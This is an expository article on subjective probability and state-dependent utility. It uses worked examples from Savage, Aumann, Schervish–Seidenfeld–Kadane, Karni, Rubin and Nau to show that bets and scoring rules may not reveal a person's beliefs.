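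Savage derives numerical probabilities by comparing an event with finely divided alternatives. Suppose she regards all 1,024 sequences of ten coin tosses as equally likely. If she would rather bet on rain than on a set of 300 sequences, but would rather bet on a set of 301 sequences than on rain, her probability of rain lies between 300/1,024 and 301/1,024, or about 0.293 and 0.294. More tosses narrow the range. Savage's continuity condition ensures that such fine divisions are always available, and he proves that exactly one probability function agrees with the whole ranking of events.

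The argument from bets to beliefs starts from the premise that a person who can choose which event will bring her the better prize chooses the event she thinks more likely. By Savage's postulate P4, her choice doesn't depend on the prizes, so her bets yield a single ranking of events. The remaining postulates ensure that exactly one probability matches that ranking. Every later step is mathematical, but the premise is about what she thinks, and none of the postulates implies it.

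### The same order, but different stakes

In *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane give an example in which the premise fails. Two prizes are worth 1 and 2 to a person if event $A$ occurs, and 2 and 4 if event $B$ occurs. Suppose one of these events must occur and she thinks them equally likely.

| Act | Utility if $A$ | Utility if $B$ | Expected utility |
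|---|---|---|---|
| Better prize if $A$, worse prize if $B$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Better prize if $B$, worse prize if $A$ | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |

She bets on $B$ because winning matters more to her there, but by Savage's definition she thinks $B$ more likely. The procedure with known chances gives a specific wrong answer. Let $d_A$ and $d_B$ be the differences in utility between the two prizes in the two events. She is indifferent between the bet on $B$ and a lottery for the better prize when its chance is

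$$p=\frac{\pi(B)\,d_B}{\pi(A)\,d_A+\pi(B)\,d_B}=\frac{0.5\times2}{0.5\times1+0.5\times2}=\frac{2}{3}.$$

This equals her probability of $B$ only if $d_A$ and $d_B$ are equal. Her preferences satisfy the state-independence axiom, since she prefers the same prize in both events. Someone who gives $A$ a probability of 1/3 and $B$ a probability of 2/3, and who values the prizes at 1 and 2 in either event, would have exactly the same preferences.

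Savage's postulates exclude some kinds of state-dependence. Wakker and Zank distinguish ordinal state-independence, in which the prizes have the same order in every state, from cardinal state-independence, in which the utility functions for different states differ only in unit and zero. P3 gives only the ordinal kind, and Wakker and Zank attribute the cardinal kind mainly to P4. The distinction disappears with Anscombe and Aumann's linear utility.

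Karni and Schmeidler use life insurance to show what P4 adds. A man's utility for a sum of money is the sum itself if he is alive, but its square root if he is dead, perhaps because his family could cope less well with financial risks without him. Let $F$ be an event of probability 1/20 in which he is alive, and $G$ an event of probability 1/3 in which he is dead. A bet that pays 100 dollars has an expected utility of $100/20=5$ on $F$ and $10/3\approx3.33$ on $G$, so he prefers to bet on $F$. If the prize is 25 dollars, the expected utilities are 1.25 and about 1.67, so he prefers $G$. He prefers more money in both states, as P3 requires, but his preferred bet changes with the prize, which violates P4.

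Violating Savage's postulate P4 does not make a person irrational. As Baccelli (2015) notes in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, P4 is a requirement for consistent measurement but is hard to defend as a requirement of rationality, since it forces a person to have the same attitude to risk in every state. Bruno de Finetti's earlier method of inferring beliefs from bets worked only for people neutral towards risk. Savage's method works for any attitude to risk that stays the same across states.

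Even cardinal state-independence is not enough for the inference to beliefs, because it allows a different unit in each state. All the prizes could be worth twice as much in $B$ as in $A$. Adding a third prize worth 3 in $A$ and 6 in $B$ to Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane's example would not violate P4. The inference must also assume that the difference in value between two prizes is the same in every state, but rescaling can change this difference without changing any choice.

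Savage makes the assumption by representing the value of a consequence with a utility that doesn't depend on the state. A constant act, which yields the same consequence in every state, therefore has the same utility in every state. In *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, Edi Karni objects that the axioms do not imply this and calls the assumption "devoid of behavioral content". No choice among Savage's acts could refute it, because rescaling leaves every such choice unchanged. So even if a person satisfies every axiom, her choices cannot test whether the probability in Savage's theorem represents her beliefs.

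Karni points out that an insurer may represent a client's present preferences correctly but attribute the wrong probabilities and utilities to him. If the client's level of care also affects the risk, the insurer may then wrongly predict his preferences after new information arrives, and offer a revised policy that he is willing to buy but that gives him the wrong incentive to take care.

### Aumann's letter and the husband's bet

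Aumann had doubts about the interpretation of such theorems. He gave Savage an example in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, which the economist Jacques Drèze printed in a 1987 book. A man loves his wife, who must have a dangerous operation, and his life would be much less worth living without her. He can bet 100 dollars on her survival or on a coin landing heads. Even if he thinks the two are equally likely, he may prefer to bet on her survival, because he would get little pleasure from the money if she died.

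Suppose that 100 dollars is worth 100 units of utility to him if she lives and 25 if she dies, and that all other sums lose value in the same proportion. He gives her a probability of 0.5 of surviving. Winning nothing has a utility of zero in either case. The bet on her survival has an expected utility of $0.5\times100=50$, and the bet on heads has $0.5\times(0.5\times100+0.5\times25)=31.25$. The lottery procedure gives her a probability of survival of

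$$\frac{0.5\times100}{0.5\times100+0.5\times25}=0.8.$$

His choices do not violate P3 or P4. Baccelli, who calls the man Mr Smith, supposes that he is a surgeon familiar with the operation, and that his wife might use his opinion to decide whether to have the operation. A decision theorist who inferred that opinion from his bets would tell her that he puts her chances at four in five, when he thinks they are one in two.

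However, 0.8 is more convenient for predicting which other bets he would accept. Consider a bet that wins him 30 dollars if she lives and costs him 100 if she dies. Suppose that her death reduces the value of losses to him in the same proportion as gains, so that losing 100 dollars counts as losing 25. He accepts the bet, because its expected utility is $0.5\times30-0.5\times25=2.5$. If money is counted equally in both states, a probability of 0.8 gives an expected gain of $0.8\times30-0.2\times100=4$ dollars, which also favours the bet. A probability of 0.5 would instead give an expected loss of 35 dollars, and the bet would look foolish.

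Karni and Schmeidler propose a definition of subjective probability for such purposes. They choose the unit of utility in each state so that, at the person's current wealth, a small extra amount of money is worth the same in every state. This makes the probability unique and preserves Kenneth Arrow's result that a risk-averse investor buys some of a risky asset exactly when its expected return exceeds that of a safe one. They say that the resulting probability need not represent what the person believes. It can also change with the person's wealth, which would be odd for an opinion about an operation.

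Other reactions by the husband would show in his bets. In one of Baccelli's variations, he would turn to a life of prayer if his wife died, and would then prefer less money to more. Suppose that he gives her death a probability of 1/3 and that a dollar would then have a utility of −1. A bet that pays a dollar if she dies has an expected utility of −1/3, while a bet that pays a dollar if something impossible happens has an expected utility of zero. By Savage's definition, he thinks the impossible event more likely than her death. His preferences violate P3, so the theorem doesn't apply.

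If her death would leave him entirely indifferent to money, he would violate neither postulate. Her death would count as a null event, and Savage's theorem would give it probability zero. Baccelli describes a similar problem with an expert on a foreign election who detests one candidate so much that she wouldn't care about any payment if he won. She believes that he will win, but someone who studied only her bets could conclude that he had no chance.

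### Redescribing the consequences

Savage replied to Aumann later that month. He acknowledged that the difficulties were real and that he had no wholly satisfactory answer, but he still thought his theory could serve as a framework for many decisions, even if fitting them into it sometimes strained common sense. He proposed describing each consequence fully enough to cover everything the person cares about. "100 dollars" is then an incomplete description, and "100 dollars and my wife alive" and "100 dollars and my wife dead" are different consequences. The husband can value them differently without any consequence changing its value from state to state.

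This answers the complaint about value, but Savage's theorem also requires every consequence to be available in every state. The husband must have preferences about an act that gives him 100 dollars and a living wife in the state where she dies during the operation. Savage accepted this, writing that he could imagine the wife dying medically and yet being restored to her husband in good health. He also wrote that he wouldn't mind being hanged if it did no damage to his health or reputation, and he thought such language strange but useful.

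*Context-Dependent Utilities*, a paper on Savage's system, points out that he assumes these constant acts exist without listing that assumption among his postulates, and describes the transfer of consequences between states as "in many cases, miraculous". The problem arises even in Savage's introductory example, which Machina (2003) reproduces in *States of the World and the State of Decision Theory*. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

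| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed | Five-egg omelette |

The table has three acts and six different consequences. If any consequence can be paired with either state, there are $6\times6=36$ acts, six of them constant. One constant act yields a six-egg omelette whether or not the sixth egg is rotten. Another yields a five-egg omelette and one destroyed good egg, even when the sixth egg is rotten and the cook has only five good ones. The descriptions of these two acts contradict themselves, so asking the cook to rank them is different from asking her to consider an unlikely act.

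The husband could leave out the impossible acts. Then "100 dollars and my wife alive" occurs only in states where she survives, and "100 dollars and my wife dead" only in states where she dies. No consequence occurs in both kinds of state, so an observer could still rescale the utilities in the states where she dies without giving any consequence two different utilities. The utility would formally depend only on the consequence, but the husband's probability would be as indeterminate as before.

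If the consequence is described only as "100 dollars", it can occur in both states, but the husband may not value it equally in both. A full description keeps its value constant but may make it impossible in one of the states. To obtain the husband's probability from his choices, Savage needs consequences that can occur in every state and have the same value in each, and the husband's choices can't show that a consequence meets these conditions.

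### Savage's small worlds

Savage discovered a related anomaly while writing his book. He thought that a person in principle faces one enormous decision problem, the grand world, which includes everything that could ever matter to her. In practice she considers a simplified problem, a small world, whose states leave out many details. A prize in a small world is therefore an act with uncertain consequences in the grand world. Someone who wins a car, for example, doesn't yet know how well it will run. Savage found that preferences in a small world could satisfy all his postulates and still yield a different probability from that of the grand world.

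His example uses a square with sides of length one. The true state is a point $(x,y)$ in the square, and the person's probability for any region is its area. In the small world she considers only $x$. Suppose the prizes are tickets, each marked with a number $k$, and a ticket pays $k$ units of utility if $y$ is smaller than $x$ and nothing otherwise. Once she knows $x$, the probability that $y$ is smaller is $x$, so the ticket is worth $kx$.

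An act in the small world gives her a ticket with the number $k(x)$ for each value of $x$. Its expected utility is

$$\int_0^1 k(x)\,x\,dx=\frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 k(x)\,2x\,dx.$$

The factor of one half doesn't affect the ranking. Someone who looks only at the small world, and assumes that a ticket with a given number is worth the same whatever $x$ is, will therefore find a utility of $k$ and a probability density of $2x$. That density gives a probability of

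$$\int_{1/2}^{1}2x\,dx=\frac{3}{4}$$

that $x$ is greater than one half, although the person's own probability is 1/2. She prefers to bet on high values of $x$ because the tickets are more likely to pay there.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane traced the anomaly to a change in which acts count as constant. Receiving a ticket marked 1 for every $x$ is a constant act in the small world but not in the grand world, where the ticket pays at only some points of the square and its expected value rises with $x$. If the tickets instead paid when $y$ was less than one half, each would be worth $k/2$ for every $x$, and the small world would give the correct probability of 1/2. If they paid when $y$ was less than $1-x$, it would give 1/4. In all three cases, the person has the same beliefs about the square and her preferences among the tickets satisfy Savage's postulates.

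Savage thought such a small world was unlikely to mislead anyone in practice, but admitted he couldn't give a usable test for recognising one. The tickets on the square are artificial, but Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane obtained the same effect with dollars and yen.

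## When the unit of payment changes the measured probability

In an example from Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane's *State-Dependent Utilities*, a dollar will buy 100, 125 or 150 yen tomorrow, depending on which of three states occurs. Suppose that a bettor, Flores, can change money freely at that rate. When the prizes are in dollars, she doesn't mind which state she wins in. An observer who measures her probabilities with dollar bets therefore gives each state a probability of 1/3.

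The observer then offers her the same bets with prizes in yen. One hundred yen will buy a dollar in the first state, 80 cents in the second and 67 cents in the third, so she would rather win them in the first. If $r_i$ is the number of yen to the dollar in state $i$, the probability that fits her yen bets is

$$q_i=\frac{\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac{1}{r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{3}\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac{1}{r_j}}.$$

| Yen to the dollar | 100 | 125 | 150 |
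|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars to the yen | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.00667 |
| Probability from dollar bets | 0.3333 | 0.3333 | 0.3333 |
| Probability from yen bets | 0.4054 | 0.3243 | 0.2703 |

This is state-by-state rescaling, with $1/r_i$ as the multiplier. Her bets in either currency satisfy all of Anscombe and Aumann's axioms, and each set of bets yields exactly one probability, but the two probabilities differ.

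The unit of payment can even change which of two events is measured as more likely. Suppose a bag holds 100 balls, 37 of them red. With dollar prizes, Flores would rather bet on drawing a red ball than on a rate of 100, because 0.37 is more than 0.3333. With yen prizes, she would rather bet on the rate, because 0.37 is less than 0.4054. By Savage's definition of "more likely", her opinion has reversed, although she has learned nothing about the bag or the rate.

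The observer might try to find out which currency has a constant value to Flores by offering her both kinds of prize together. She would rather have 120 yen than a dollar if the rate is 100, and a dollar rather than 120 yen if it is 150. These preferences violate the state-independence axiom, so the observer learns that at least one of the currencies changes in value to her from state to state, but not which. If a dollar is worth the same to her in every state, she thinks the three rates equally likely. If a yen is, she thinks a rate of 100 the most likely. If neither is, but a package of one dollar and 125 yen has a constant value, her probabilities are about 0.370, 0.329 and 0.301. The first answer is the natural one if she lives in Texas and buys everything in dollars, but the observer can't learn that from her bets.

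### Why no one can exploit the difference

Although Flores appears to give the same event two probabilities, an opponent cannot exploit her by buying a bet from her at the lower price and selling it back to her at the higher one. The reason depends on how many yen she would accept for a dollar today, before the exchange rate is known.

In dollars, a yen that she will certainly receive tomorrow is worth

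$$\tfrac13(0.01+0.008+0.00667)=0.008222,$$

so she regards one dollar as a fair exchange for $1/0.008222=121.62$ yen. In yen, a dollar that she will certainly receive is worth

$$0.4054\times100+0.3243\times125+0.2703\times150=121.62.$$

The two calculations agree. An observer makes an error only if he mixes them, for instance by averaging the three rates, weighted by the probabilities from the dollar bets. This gives 125 yen, which is worth about 1.03 dollars to her.

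The opponent buys from Flores a bet that pays 100 dollars if tomorrow's rate is 100 yen to the dollar, for which she charges 33.33 dollars. He also sells her a bet that pays 10,000 yen at the same rate, for which she pays 4,054 yen. At a rate of 100, the two prizes are worth the same and cancel out. He has bought at 0.33 and sold at 0.41 per unit of prize, but in different currencies. At her exchange rate today, 121.62 yen to the dollar, 4,054 yen is worth 33.33 dollars, so she has paid what she received. If they settle the prices tomorrow instead, she loses 7.21 dollars at a rate of 100, but gains 0.90 at 125 and 6.31 at 150.

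Those three results add up to zero. Every trade that Flores considers fair, whether a dollar bet, a yen bet or an exchange of currency, has an average dollar value of zero over the three states. Any collection of these trades therefore also averages zero, so it can't lose money in all three states. Flores thus meets de Finetti's definition of a coherent person, which is someone whose fair bets can't be combined to guarantee her a loss.

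### What a Dutch book can detect

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to the person who accepts them. De Finetti asked people for the price at which they would take either side of a bet paying one unit if an event occurred. He showed that people whose prices break the rules of probability are exposed to a Dutch book. Suppose Flores priced the dollar bets on the three rates at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.35. An opponent who sold her all three would collect 1.10 dollars and pay out one dollar, whatever happened. If the prices added up to less than one dollar, he would buy the bets from her instead.

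The currency makes no difference to this test. Exchange rates are positive, so a sure loss in dollars is a sure loss in yen. Flores's actual dollar prices and her yen prices each add up to one, and both lists pass. But they can't both be her degrees of belief about the same exchange rate. Philosophers have used Dutch books to argue that rational degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability. That argument also assumes that the price a person considers fair equals her degree of belief, and the guaranteed loss doesn't show whether this is true. Baccelli mentions state-dependent utility as a complication for such arguments.

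De Finetti's theory includes the premise by assuming that if a bet pays the number $x$ in some state, then $x$ is the payment's utility to the person in that state, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues explain in *When No Price Is Right*. Nau (2001), in *De Finetti was Right*, points out that de Finetti defined probabilities as betting rates for money, even though those rates could in principle depend on how much money is worth in each state.

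The usual defence is to keep the stakes small. Diecidue and Wakker (2002) note that de Finetti's principle requires utility to be linear in the payments, which they consider reasonable for small sums. Small sums deal with risk aversion because almost any smooth utility function is close to a straight line over a few dollars. But the line may be steeper in one state than in another, and reducing the stakes doesn't remove that difference.

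A vineyard owner will have 100,000 dollars if there is no hail and 50,000 if there is. Her utility is the logarithm of her total wealth, in every state, so an extra dollar is worth twice as much to her when she is half as rich. She gives hail a probability of 0.2. For a small bet on hail, the price she considers fair, per dollar of prize, is

$$\frac{0.2\times2}{0.2\times2+0.8\times1}=\frac13.$$

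If the prize is one cent, she will pay a third of a cent. The gap between 0.2 and 0.33 comes from what she already has at stake in the weather. The bet works as a little insurance, so the higher price isn't a mistake. It doesn't require unusual tastes either, since the same utility function applies to her total wealth whether or not it hails. Nau's *Research Summary* gives the general rule that betting odds reveal numbers proportional to the product of a person's probabilities and her marginal utilities for money. Specialists in asset pricing call these numbers risk neutral probabilities.

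### The currency of a loss

In *The Effect of Exchange Rates on Statistical Decisions* (2013), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane argue that anyone who ranks decisions by loss must account for the currency in which the loss is paid. Textbooks usually treat a loss as a number without a unit. The argument applies to Bayesians and to people who use the minimax rule, which chooses the act with the smallest worst-case loss and requires no prior.

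A small table shows the problem. An importer must choose between sea and air shipping before she knows whether the exchange rate will be 100 or 150 yen to the dollar. Losses are in thousands, and the yen figures are the dollar figures converted at each column's rate.

| | Rate of 100 | Rate of 150 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea, in dollars | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Air, in dollars | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Sea, in yen | 400 | 1,350 | 1,350 |
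| Air, in yen | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 |

The minimax choice is sea if she keeps her accounts in dollars and air if she keeps them in yen, although she would owe the same debts either way. Letting her choose at random doesn't remove the dependence on currency, because the minimax probability of shipping by sea is then 6/11 in dollars and 8/27 in yen. Minimax regret, which compares each loss with the lowest loss available in the same state, also gives sea in dollars and air in yen.

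A Bayesian can avoid the reversal by changing her probabilities along with the unit. Suppose that the importer's dollar bets give each rate a probability of 1/2. Her expected losses are then 6.5 thousand dollars by sea and 7 by air, so she ships by sea. If she kept the probabilities at 1/2 and switched to yen, she would get 875 thousand by sea and 800 thousand by air, and would ship by air. Her yen bets, however, give the rates probabilities in the ratio of 1/100 to 1/150, or 0.6 and 0.4. With these the expected losses are

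$$0.6\times400+0.4\times1{,}350=780\quad\text{and}\quad0.6\times1{,}000+0.4\times600=840.$$

Each is 120 times the corresponding dollar figure, and she ships by sea again.

The minimax rule has no prior that could be adjusted to offset a change of unit. It is often recommended to people who are unwilling to assign probabilities, but they still have to decide how a loss in one state compares with a loss in another, which is what an observer of their bets would need to know to separate belief from value. The weaker judgement that one act has a lower loss than another in every state doesn't depend on the unit. Statisticians can therefore rule out inadmissible procedures, those for which some other procedure does at least as well in every state and better in at least one, without settling on a unit.

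### Paying people to report their probabilities

Instead of offering bets, an observer can ask a person for a probability and pay her using a scoring rule, which sets the payment for each possible report and outcome. The rule is proper if she maximizes her expected payment by reporting her actual probability. According to *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, researchers have used such rules to share rewards among people who evaluate one another and to collect opinions on political and economic events, among other things.

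The quadratic rule is a common example. For a report $r$, it pays $1-(1-r)^2$ if event $A$ occurs and $1-r^2$ if it doesn't. A person whose probability for $A$ is $p$ expects

$$p\,[1-(1-r)^2]+(1-p)\,[1-r^2].$$

The derivative with respect to $r$ is $2(p-r)$, which is zero when $r=p$, so honesty pays best. This calculation treats a unit of payment as equally valuable whether or not $A$ occurs. Let it be worth $v_A$ if $A$ occurs and $v_N$ if it doesn't, and let $S_A(r)$ and $S_N(r)$ be the payments under any proper rule. Her expected utility is

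$$p\,v_A\,S_A(r)+(1-p)\,v_N\,S_N(r)=M\,[\,q\,S_A(r)+(1-q)\,S_N(r)\,],$$

$$\text{where}\quad M=p\,v_A+(1-p)\,v_N\quad\text{and}\quad q=\frac{p\,v_A}{M}.$$

The factor $M$ doesn't depend on her report, and the other factor is the expected payment of someone whose probability is $q$. Because the rule is proper, her best report is $q$. Switching to a different proper rule wouldn't change this, since any rule that makes one person report $p$ because it is proper also makes the other report $q$.

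To check this with Flores, suppose she values dollars equally in all three states and reports her probability that the rate will be 100, under a quadratic rule that pays at most 10,000 yen. If the rate is 100, 10,000 yen will buy 100 dollars. If it isn't, they will buy 73.33 dollars on average. An honest report of 1/3 has an expected value of 61.98 dollars, while a report of 0.4054 has an expected value of 62.40 dollars. If the same rule paid in dollars, her best report would be 1/3.

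Reporting honestly costs her only about 43 cents. A person with even a mild preference for telling the truth might readily give that up, and her report would then be accurate because of that preference rather than the scoring rule.

Risk aversion also distorts reports, and has received more attention. In 1970 Winkler and Murphy studied the quadratic rule and found that risk-seeking people report sharper distributions than they believe, while risk-averse people report flatter ones. One remedy is to pay in lottery tickets, so that the score becomes the chance of winning a fixed prize. A person who maximises expected utility values that chance linearly, whatever her attitude to risk. But the prize may still be worth more in one state than in another. The husband in Aumann's example, to whom money is worth four times as much if his wife survives her operation, would still report her chance of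 survival as 0.8 when he thinks it is 0.5. Baccelli therefore calls state-dependent utility an even greater challenge for scoring rules than risk aversion.

### When the unit makes no difference

Let $X$ be the number of dollars that a yen will buy, and take all averages with the probabilities from dollar bets. The probability of $A$ from yen bets is then

$$q(A)=p(A)\,\frac{E[X\mid A]}{E[X]}.$$

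For an event $A$ with positive probability, the measured probability is the same in both currencies exactly when $E[X\mid A]=E[X]$, meaning that learning $A$ has occurred wouldn't change the expected value of a yen in dollars. A fixed exchange rate satisfies this condition, and so does a rate independent of $A$, which is why Flores gives the red ball a probability of 0.37 in both currencies. The rate may even depend on $A$ if the yen's expected dollar value doesn't. For example, if the rate will be 100 or 150 yen to the dollar with equal chances when $A$ occurs, and 120 when it doesn't, a yen is worth 1/120 of a dollar on average in both cases. When the condition holds for every state in a loss table, converting the expected losses multiplies them all by the same number, so neither the Bayesian nor the minimax ranking changes.

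An observer could test the condition by measuring a probability in two currencies. If the answers differ, something is wrong, but they can also match when both are wrong, because the currencies may gain or lose value together. If his wife died, the husband would get less pleasure from yen as well as from dollars, so both would give 0.8. The measured number is a belief only if the unit has the same expected value to the person whether or not the event occurs.

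Kadane and Winkler (1988), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, examine lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes, and show that an expert's answers can depend on both the payments and the expert's other stakes in the event. Keeping the payments small is therefore not enough. The expert's fortune, apart from the payments, must also be independent of the event, and the vineyard owner's is not.

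How much a person's reported probability differs from their actual probability depends on the ratio $v_A/v_N$, where $v_A$ is the value to them of a unit of payment if the event occurs and $v_N$ is its value if the event doesn't occur.

| Actual probability | Report if the ratio is 1.05 | Report if it is 1.5 | Report if it is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
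| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

When people in a laboratory bet on coloured balls or on strangers' answers, the ratio should be very close to one. It is probably close enough in many economic forecasts too. If prices will be 5 per cent higher in one case than in the other, a cash reward buys about 5 per cent less in the first case, and the resulting error is smaller than most people's uncertainty about their own probabilities. Large swings in exchange rates can move the ratio further from one, and Schervish and colleagues write that allowing for state-dependent utility is particularly important in financial applications.

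The condition is hardest to meet when experts assess events that would upset their own lives. Insurers often need such assessments because, as Baccelli observes, catastrophes are too rare to leave much statistical data, and insurers usually have to rely on expert opinion. A hydrologist who lives on a flood plain might find money four times as useful after a flood. If she thought the probability of a flood was 0.1, a proper scoring rule would give her a reason to report 0.31.

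## Theories of choice that leave probability and utility joined

The theorems of Savage and of Anscombe and Aumann each yield a single probability because they give every prize the same utility in every state. Herman Rubin omitted this restriction in *A Weak System of Axioms for "Rational" Behavior and the Nonseparability of Utility from Prior* (1987), the article that contains his remark about the product of prior and loss. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory in which people have preferences among propositions. The probability in their theory is also not unique, but for a different reason.

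Rubin had raised the problem long before 1987, and the economist Kenneth Arrow credited a lecture Rubin gave in 1964. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, report Arrow's version, from a 1974 paper on insurance. Arrow claimed that when the value of a prize depends on the state, observations cannot uniquely separate a person's tastes from her beliefs. He therefore explicitly assumed that the probabilities were objective.

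### Rubin's axioms

Wechsler explains in *Rationality in Rubin's Sense* (1991) that Rubin was looking for a consistent way of deciding that was not Bayesian, and assumed as little as possible to leave room for one. He didn't find one, because his axioms imply that people maximise a utility, although they don't imply a probability separate from the utility.

Rubin starts from choices, whereas most earlier systems start from preferences between acts. For each set of acts, he takes as given which of them the person would choose, and he lets her randomise, for instance by spinning a roulette wheel to decide between two acts. Some theorists object that using a roulette wheel already introduces probabilities. To avoid this, Peter Fishburn suggested adding the random mixtures to the list of acts, but Wechsler notes that a person who picks a mixture still needs a wheel to carry it out.

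Rubin's first axiom requires the person to choose something from any set of one, two or three acts. The second requires her choice to stay the same if someone removes acts she was not going to choose. If we ignore randomised choices, these two axioms are enough to rule out cyclic preferences. Suppose Adams would take tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. If someone offers her all three, she must take one. If she takes tea, removing the coffee should make no difference, but between tea and juice she takes juice. Taking coffee or juice leads to the same kind of contradiction.

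The third axiom, which Rubin called "nature isn't against you", applies when chance decides which of several problems a person will face. If a coin toss determines whether Adams chooses between two drinks or between two sandwiches, she should pick the same drink she would have picked if drinks were the only possibility. She might have a reason to coordinate her plans against an opponent who could read them before setting the problem, but the coin toss doesn't depend on her plans. Two more axioms deal with infinite sets of acts and with continuity.

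From these five axioms, Rubin derives a utility for choices in which the person knows the state. Each state $s_i$ has its own function $U_i(a)$, which her choices determine except for its zero and its unit. Wechsler calls these functions conditional utilities. A sixth axiom, equivalent to Savage's sure-thing principle, connects them with the choices she makes before she knows the state. Roughly, if Adams would choose one act over another whichever state she learned to be true, she should also choose it before she learns anything. With a finite number of states, the overall utility of an act is then

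$$U(a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,U_i(a),$$

where no weight $w_i$ is negative. The overall utility of a random mixture is the average of the overall utilities of the acts in it, and each conditional utility averages in the same way. A quantity that depends only on the conditional utilities, averages as they do, and never falls when one of them rises must be a weighted sum of them, apart from a constant that makes no difference to any choice.

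This looks like the formula for expected utility, but the weights need not be probabilities. The unit of each $U_i$ is arbitrary, and there is a separate one for every state. Suppose that a person does have a probability $\pi_i$ for state $s_i$, and that her real utility in that state is $\alpha_i U_i$. Her weight is then

$$w_i=\pi_i\,\alpha_i.$$

For Adams, let the unit in each state be the difference between treating the patient and sending the patient home. Her weights are $0.1\times9=0.9$ for disease and $0.9\times1=0.9$ for health. They add up to 1.8, so they are not probabilities. Dividing each by 1.8 gives 0.5 and 0.5, which are probabilities but match Baker's prior instead of hers. With infinitely many states, the weights can have an infinite total, as in the earlier example of the success rate, and then dividing by the total doesn't produce probabilities.

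Rubin explains his theory by comparing the states to the members of a group. Two people share an office and must agree on a temperature. A colleague who watches them finds that they always choose the temperature that maximises twice the first person's utility plus the second person's. The first person may have more influence, or the colleague may have measured her utility in a unit that is too large. To find out which, he would have to compare how strongly the two people feel, and economists generally doubt that choices allow such a comparison. In Rubin's theory, a person deciding under uncertainty is like the group, with one member for each state. The weight of a state combines its influence on her, which is her probability for it, with the strength of her feelings in that state. Wechsler relates this to Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem, on the difficulty of constructing a group's preference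 from those of its members.

Rubin did not regard the missing separation as a defect, and held that people can behave coherently, and remain Bayesian, without it. He also pointed out that anyone can still use a separate probability and utility, or add axioms that imply them. His result rules out the claim that rationality alone, in the weak sense of his six axioms, forces a person to have a separate probability and utility.

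### People who cannot compare every pair of acts

Rubin's person has one system of weights. In 2004 Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld extended his approach to people with incomplete preferences, who may neither prefer one of two acts nor be indifferent between them. Their *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty* continues this theory, which they call "Rubinesque". It describes a person by a set of pairs, each consisting of a probability and a utility. An act is admissible if at least one pair makes it the best available, and she rejects all the others.

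One of their examples has three acts and a prize with a utility of 1. The first act wins the prize if it rains, and the second wins it if it stays dry. The third has a utility of 0.4 in either case. The person's probability of rain is indeterminate, ranging from 0.25 to 0.75. If only the first and third acts are available, she can't reject the third, because it is better when the probability of rain is 0.25. If only the second and third are available, she still can't reject the third, because it is better when the probability is 0.75. But she rejects the third when all three are available, because for every probability one of the first two has an expected utility of at least 0.5.

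Pairwise choices therefore leave something out, and two people who make the same ones can still hold different beliefs. Suppose that Ito's set contains every probability of rain from 0.25 to 0.75, while Jansen's contains only 0.25 and 0.75. Perhaps Jansen has consulted two forecasting models and thinks one of them is right, but doesn't know which. The difference in expected utility between two acts is linear in the probability of rain, so an act that is better at both ends is better everywhere in between. Ito and Jansen therefore agree about every pair of acts. If the utility of the third act is raised to 0.5, all three acts are equally good at a probability of 0.5, so Ito rejects none of them. Jansen rejects the third, because the first is better at 0.75 and the second is better at 0.25.

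Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that for any probability $p$ over finitely many states, one can construct a short list of acts from which a person rejects nothing exactly when $p$ belongs to her set of probabilities. Any two different sets of probabilities therefore lead to different choices from some list.

The gaps in a set can matter in practice. Suppose a person gives two events a probability of 0.2 each or 0.8 each, and regards them as independent in either case. If an observer averages the two cases, each event has a probability of 0.5, so independence would require a probability of 0.25 that both occur, but the average is $(0.04+0.64)/2=0.34$. The observer would then expect her to pay for information about one event before betting on the other, though she would not do so under either of her own probabilities.

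The theorem about lists of acts assumes that the prize is worth the same in every state. Without that assumption, choices among three or more acts fail to separate probability from utility, just as choices between two do. Rescaling any probability-utility pair in a person's set state by state leaves the same acts best in every list, so her choices don't change. Seeing more of what she rejects helps an observer learn how indeterminate her opinions are, but not how much of each weight reflects belief rather than utility.

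Incomplete preferences also weaken the axiom that Anscombe and Aumann used to separate probability from utility. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau analyses an example from earlier work by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane. Two trustees, Hall and Khan, act only when both strictly prefer the same option. There are two states and three prizes, and both trustees value the worst prize at 0 and the best at 1 in either state.

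| | Probability of state 1 | Value of the middle prize in state 1 | Value of the middle prize in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Khan | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average of the two | 0.2 | 0.325 | 0.231 |

The last row describes someone whose expected utility for every act is the average of Hall's and Khan's. In state 1, the average of probability times value for the middle prize is $(0.1\times0.1+0.3\times0.4)/2=0.065$, and dividing by the average probability of 0.2 gives her value for the prize, 0.325. She shares every preference that Hall and Khan share, but the middle prize is worth more to her in state 1 than in state 2. The preferences shared by two people whose values are constant across states therefore also fit a third person whose values vary by state.

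Nau shows that if preferences are complete, the state-independence axiom leaves exactly one representation, in which a probability multiplies a utility that does not depend on the state. If preferences are incomplete, the axiom guarantees only that at least one of the representations has this form. The others may be like the last row of the table, and a theorist who wants to exclude them needs a stronger axiom.

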